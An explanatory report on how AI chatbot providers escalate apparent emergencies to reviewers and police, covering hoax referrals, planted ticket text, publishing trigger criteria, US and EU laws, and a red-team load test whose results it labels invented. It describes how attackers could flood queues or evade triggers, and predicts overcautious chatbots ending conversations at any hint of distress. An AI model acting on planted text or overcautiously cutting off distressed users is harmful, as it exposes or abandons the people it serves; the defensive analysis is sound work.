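Text alone should never give a user or a model more permissions. Emergency access should require a person whose identity the service has confirmed, expire after a set time, and leave a record for an auditor. The hackers who fooled Apple and Meta show that a police email address and a familiar form are not enough to confirm an identity. Ordinary software outside the model should enforce these conditions, so that text planted in a ticket can't change them.

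A time limit reduces the damage someone with a stolen login can do. At two records a minute, the thief can open 60 in half an hour, compared with 2,880 in a day. But the limit does almost nothing for the person whose record the thief opens first, and only the threat of an audit protects them.

This rule will sometimes stop a genuine rescuer, such as a doctor on their first day whose login doesn't work yet. A colleague with confirmed access could vouch for the doctor. A neighbour trying to reach someone who has taken an overdose may have nobody to vouch for them, so a reviewer must be able to make an exception within minutes. This power makes reviewers' accounts more attractive to attackers, and Ditz and colleagues already list staff credentials among the things an operator must protect.

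### Check before calling the police, and make sure a cancellation arrives

A company should look for evidence beyond the chat before it refers someone to the police, but be careful about what it does when that evidence is missing. In the earlier example of 1,000 flagged conversations, better-trained reviewers made about 11 referrals, and about one of them was a fake written in a victim's name.

Now suppose the company adds an identity check that stops 80% of the fakes. The check also wrongly stops 10% of the other cases, perhaps because the person is travelling or has borrowed a phone.

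| Type of case | Referrals before the check | Cases the check stops |
|---|---|---|
| Real threat | 9 | 0.9 |
| Fake in a victim's name | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| Harmless conversation | 1 | 0.1 |

Just over half of the stopped cases are real threats. If a missed attack is much worse than a mistaken police visit, the company shouldn't drop these cases. It should still tell the police when danger seems imminent, but explain that someone else may have written the messages. It can wait for better evidence when there is more time.

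Friends or relatives may provide some of that evidence. OpenAI said in April 2026 that it would soon let adults name a trusted contact, whom it could notify if the user might need support. A contact could phone the user and find out within minutes that a message was a joke. But some users may come to fear the person they named, so the company should let them change the contact easily and privately.

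If reviewers find a mistake after making a referral, the correction has to reach the last person acting on that referral, which didn't happen in time in the Baltimore County school case. In the earlier example, a correction passed through three organisations had a 73% chance of arriving in time. If the company also contacts the responding officers directly, with a separate 90% chance of success, the chance that at least one correction arrives in time rises to 97%. If the company asked the officers to confirm receipt, it would know when to try again.

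Retractions can be false too. A violent partner could take someone's phone and type that the emergency was a joke. The reviewer should therefore consider a retraction along with the other evidence, and only the reviewer should be able to cancel the referral.

### Should companies publish their trigger criteria?

Chatbot users have good reason to want to know when a stranger might read their messages or the police might hear about them. Outside auditors also need to know the rules to check whether a company follows them. But published criteria can help people game the system, as some patients at British general practices did once they learned which words worked.

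Ditz and colleagues include decision protocols in the information that outsiders should not be able to see, but they also say that transparency makes attacks easier to detect and helps auditors.

Keeping escalation triggers secret probably does more to prevent evasion than to prevent false alarms. Someone planning violence could use an exact list to avoid the triggers, but someone faking a threat hardly needs one, because anyone can guess that a threat to shoot people will attract attention. Hiding the general criteria would therefore do little to stop hoaxes, and it would leave honest users unsure what gets escalated. Secrecy is more useful for identity checks, because an impostor who knew which details a company compared could try to copy them.

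As a reasonable compromise, the company could publish the kinds of danger that lead to a review, who makes the decision, which outside bodies may be told, how to appeal and how often reviewers are wrong. It could keep exact phrases, score thresholds, identity checks and test cases private. Some suicidal users might still say less if they knew a person could read their messages, but the company could at least tell them in its policy that few reviews lead to a referral.

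California has chosen a similar compromise for children's safety. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) gives the text of a law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. Companies that let children use companion chatbots will have to publish a high-level description of their crisis protocols. Independent auditors will check whether companies comply, and the lead auditor must certify the results under penalty of perjury. The attorney general can obtain an audit report for cause but must keep it confidential, so outsiders will have to trust the auditor and the attorney general on the details.

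### Do the rules leave room to dismiss a false alarm?

A company can follow these design rules only if the law lets its reviewers decide that an alarm is false. The main laws and proposals generally allow this, though some give companies a strong reason to be cautious.

| Law or proposal | What sets it off | What has to follow | Room to dismiss a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York University framework (proposed) | A credible, specific and imminent threat of serious violence | A referral after human review | Yes, during the review |
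| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Use of a high-risk AI system | People must be able to oversee it | Yes, they can override the system |
| California's SB 243 | A user expresses suicidal thoughts | A message about crisis services | No human decision required |
| California's SB 1119 | The company determines that a child is in credible and imminent danger of self-harm | Notice to a linked parent, or a direct route to a helpline | Yes, before that determination |
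| California's AB 1988 (not enacted) | Two credible crisis statements within 72 hours | A pause until a human reviews the case | Yes, but the chat stops first |

The New York University framework is the most detailed of these on violence. The Social Science Research Council's *Between 988 and 911* (the American phone numbers for mental-health crises and for emergencies) summarises the 2026 report from the university's Center on Tech Policy that sets it out. The framework separates what a company does itself from what it reports to the government. A company would report only credible, specific and imminent threats of serious violence to the government, and only after human review. It could use its own judgement about worrying content that was not clearly illegal, and 988 might offer support in cases linked to a mental-health crisis.

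Under the framework, companies would have to disclose an escalation policy and follow it, but they would have no general duty to monitor conversations. They would be accountable for implementing the policy in good faith, which should protect a company whose reviewer followed the policy and dismissed a threat that turned out to be real.

Requiring a threat to be specific would make false referrals harder to arrange, because reviewers could check the details. But it could also exclude a real attacker who never gave any details. OpenAI's more flexible criteria allow for such a person, which also makes the criteria easier to abuse.

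Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems and doesn't specify which emergencies companies must report. The people overseeing such a system must be able to disregard or reverse its output, which allows them to dismiss a false alarm. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. The Act's high-risk list includes software that classifies emergency calls or sets priorities for sending police, firefighters or ambulances. An escalation rule alone doesn't put an ordinary chatbot on that list.

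SB 243, which the California Legislature passed in 2025, requires companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the chatbot must send a message referring them to a crisis service. Companies must publish details of the protocol. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026*. It doesn't require a human to review the message or anyone to call the police, so a false alarm normally does very little harm.

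SB 243 could still make companies overreact. People harmed by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). If an unnecessary crisis message costs a company $1 in annoyed customers and a missing one costs it $1,000, then under the threshold rule the company should show the message whenever the chance that it is needed exceeds 0.1%. Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* predicts that chatbots will respond to any hint of distress by giving crisis numbers or ending the conversation. Giving crisis numbers is mostly harmless, but ending the conversation could leave a distressed person feeling rejected.

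Companies also have little guidance on how sensitive their detectors should be. Hanson found that nearly a dozen states had recently passed laws requiring companion chatbots to detect suicidal thoughts, but that none of the laws sets a specific threshold for ending a conversation. Several require "evidence-based methods", but Hanson knew of no highly accurate method that works at scale outside clinical settings. Too many false reports could also overwhelm the systems states use to collect data on referrals.

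AI companies also face growing pressure over violence. In early December 2026, a coalition of American state and local prosecutors urged them to expand their safeguards against people planning gun violence, according to ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026).

SB 1119's duties begin in July 2027. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reported that companies would have to alert parents if a chatbot detected a threat of self-harm, but the law's text is more flexible. The company first has to determine that the threat is credible and imminent, which gives reviewers a chance to reject a false alarm. It can then either notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. It must not notify the parent if doing so would risk serious harm to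 the child.

A false alarm that gets past the reviewer could have lasting effects, because once a company has given notice under this rule, it has to keep any conversation that indicates a risk of self-harm for at least three years. A brother who typed a fake threat on his sister's account could leave her with that record. The law also requires a way for third parties to report child-safety incidents directly to the company. This could help a worried friend, but it also gives people another way to send false reports, so the company should limit each reporter's share of that queue too.

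AB 1988 would have gone further by requiring human review. The chatbot would have had to warn the user after a first credible crisis statement. After a second within 72 hours, it would have had to stop replying until a human reviewed the case and documented the reason for their decision. The bill defined such statements by context "rather than keyword detection alone". According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026), the bill did not dictate the outcome, so the reviewer could have dismissed the alarm and restarted the chat.

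Two convincing false statements would therefore have been enough to force a review, and many of them could have kept the chatbot paused for other people. If 20 reviewers had 1,000 false cases to clear first, a suicidal user would have waited 50 minutes for the chatbot to reply again, with only a message about 988 on the screen. An earlier version of the bill avoided this problem because the pause ended after 20 minutes and no review was needed. The bill passed the Assembly, but GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026) records that the bill's author had the final hearing in a Senate committee cancelled in June 2026.

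### A test under normal and hostile load

A provider could test whether its escalation system resists abuse by running the same shift twice, once with ordinary traffic and once with a flood of false emergencies. It should use a copy of the queue, so that no real user has to wait, and reviewers who are not needed on the live queue. Clinicians and threat experts would write 100 emergencies and mix them with realistic harmless conversations. Some emergencies should be indirect. Hanson describes a chatbot that treated a vague remark about death as a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources.

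For the hostile run, the provider would need a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses. Ditz and colleagues recommend such teams for human oversight generally. The team would add false emergencies from many accounts and choose when to send them. The table gives invented results for a test in which the false emergencies raise the number of flagged cases from 1,000 to 2,000.

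| Result | Normal load | Hostile load |
|---|---|---|
| Test emergencies | 100 | 100 |
| Flagged by the detector | 95 | 95 |
| Recognised by a reviewer | 86 | 76 |
| Recognised before the deadline | 85 | 46 |
| Precision of the flags | 9.5% | 4.8% |
| Time within which reviewers open 95% of cases | 5 minutes | 90 minutes |

Counting late reviews as misses, the system misses 15 emergencies under normal load and 54 under hostile load. The detector performs equally well in both cases. Under hostile load, reviewers wrongly dismiss 19 of the emergencies the detector flags and recognise another 30 too late. This provider would probably gain more from changing the queue or hiring reviewers than from buying a better detector.

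Precision alone would not show this, because it would fall by half whenever the red team doubled the number of flags, even if reviewers handled every case perfectly. An average waiting time could also hide a few very long delays, so the provider should report how long the slowest cases took. Data & Society's *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* recommends timelines for responding to reports of harmful chatbot replies, including human review of high-risk complaints. Such a deadline offers little protection if the provider meets it only when few reports come in.

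The provider should decide in advance what counts as a pass. It should also repeat the test, because 100 emergencies give only a rough estimate. A result of 46 out of 100 is compatible with a true rate from about 36% to 56%. The provider should also practise sending a referral and then cancelling it, with police contacts who know it is an exercise, and measure how long the cancellation takes to reach them all.

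The same test could help a provider decide how much to publish. In one hostile run, the red team would know only the public policy. In another, it would also know the private triggers and thresholds. If it caused false alarms about as easily both times, secrecy would do little to prevent them. Before publishing the details, the provider would still need a separate test in which people try to avoid detection.
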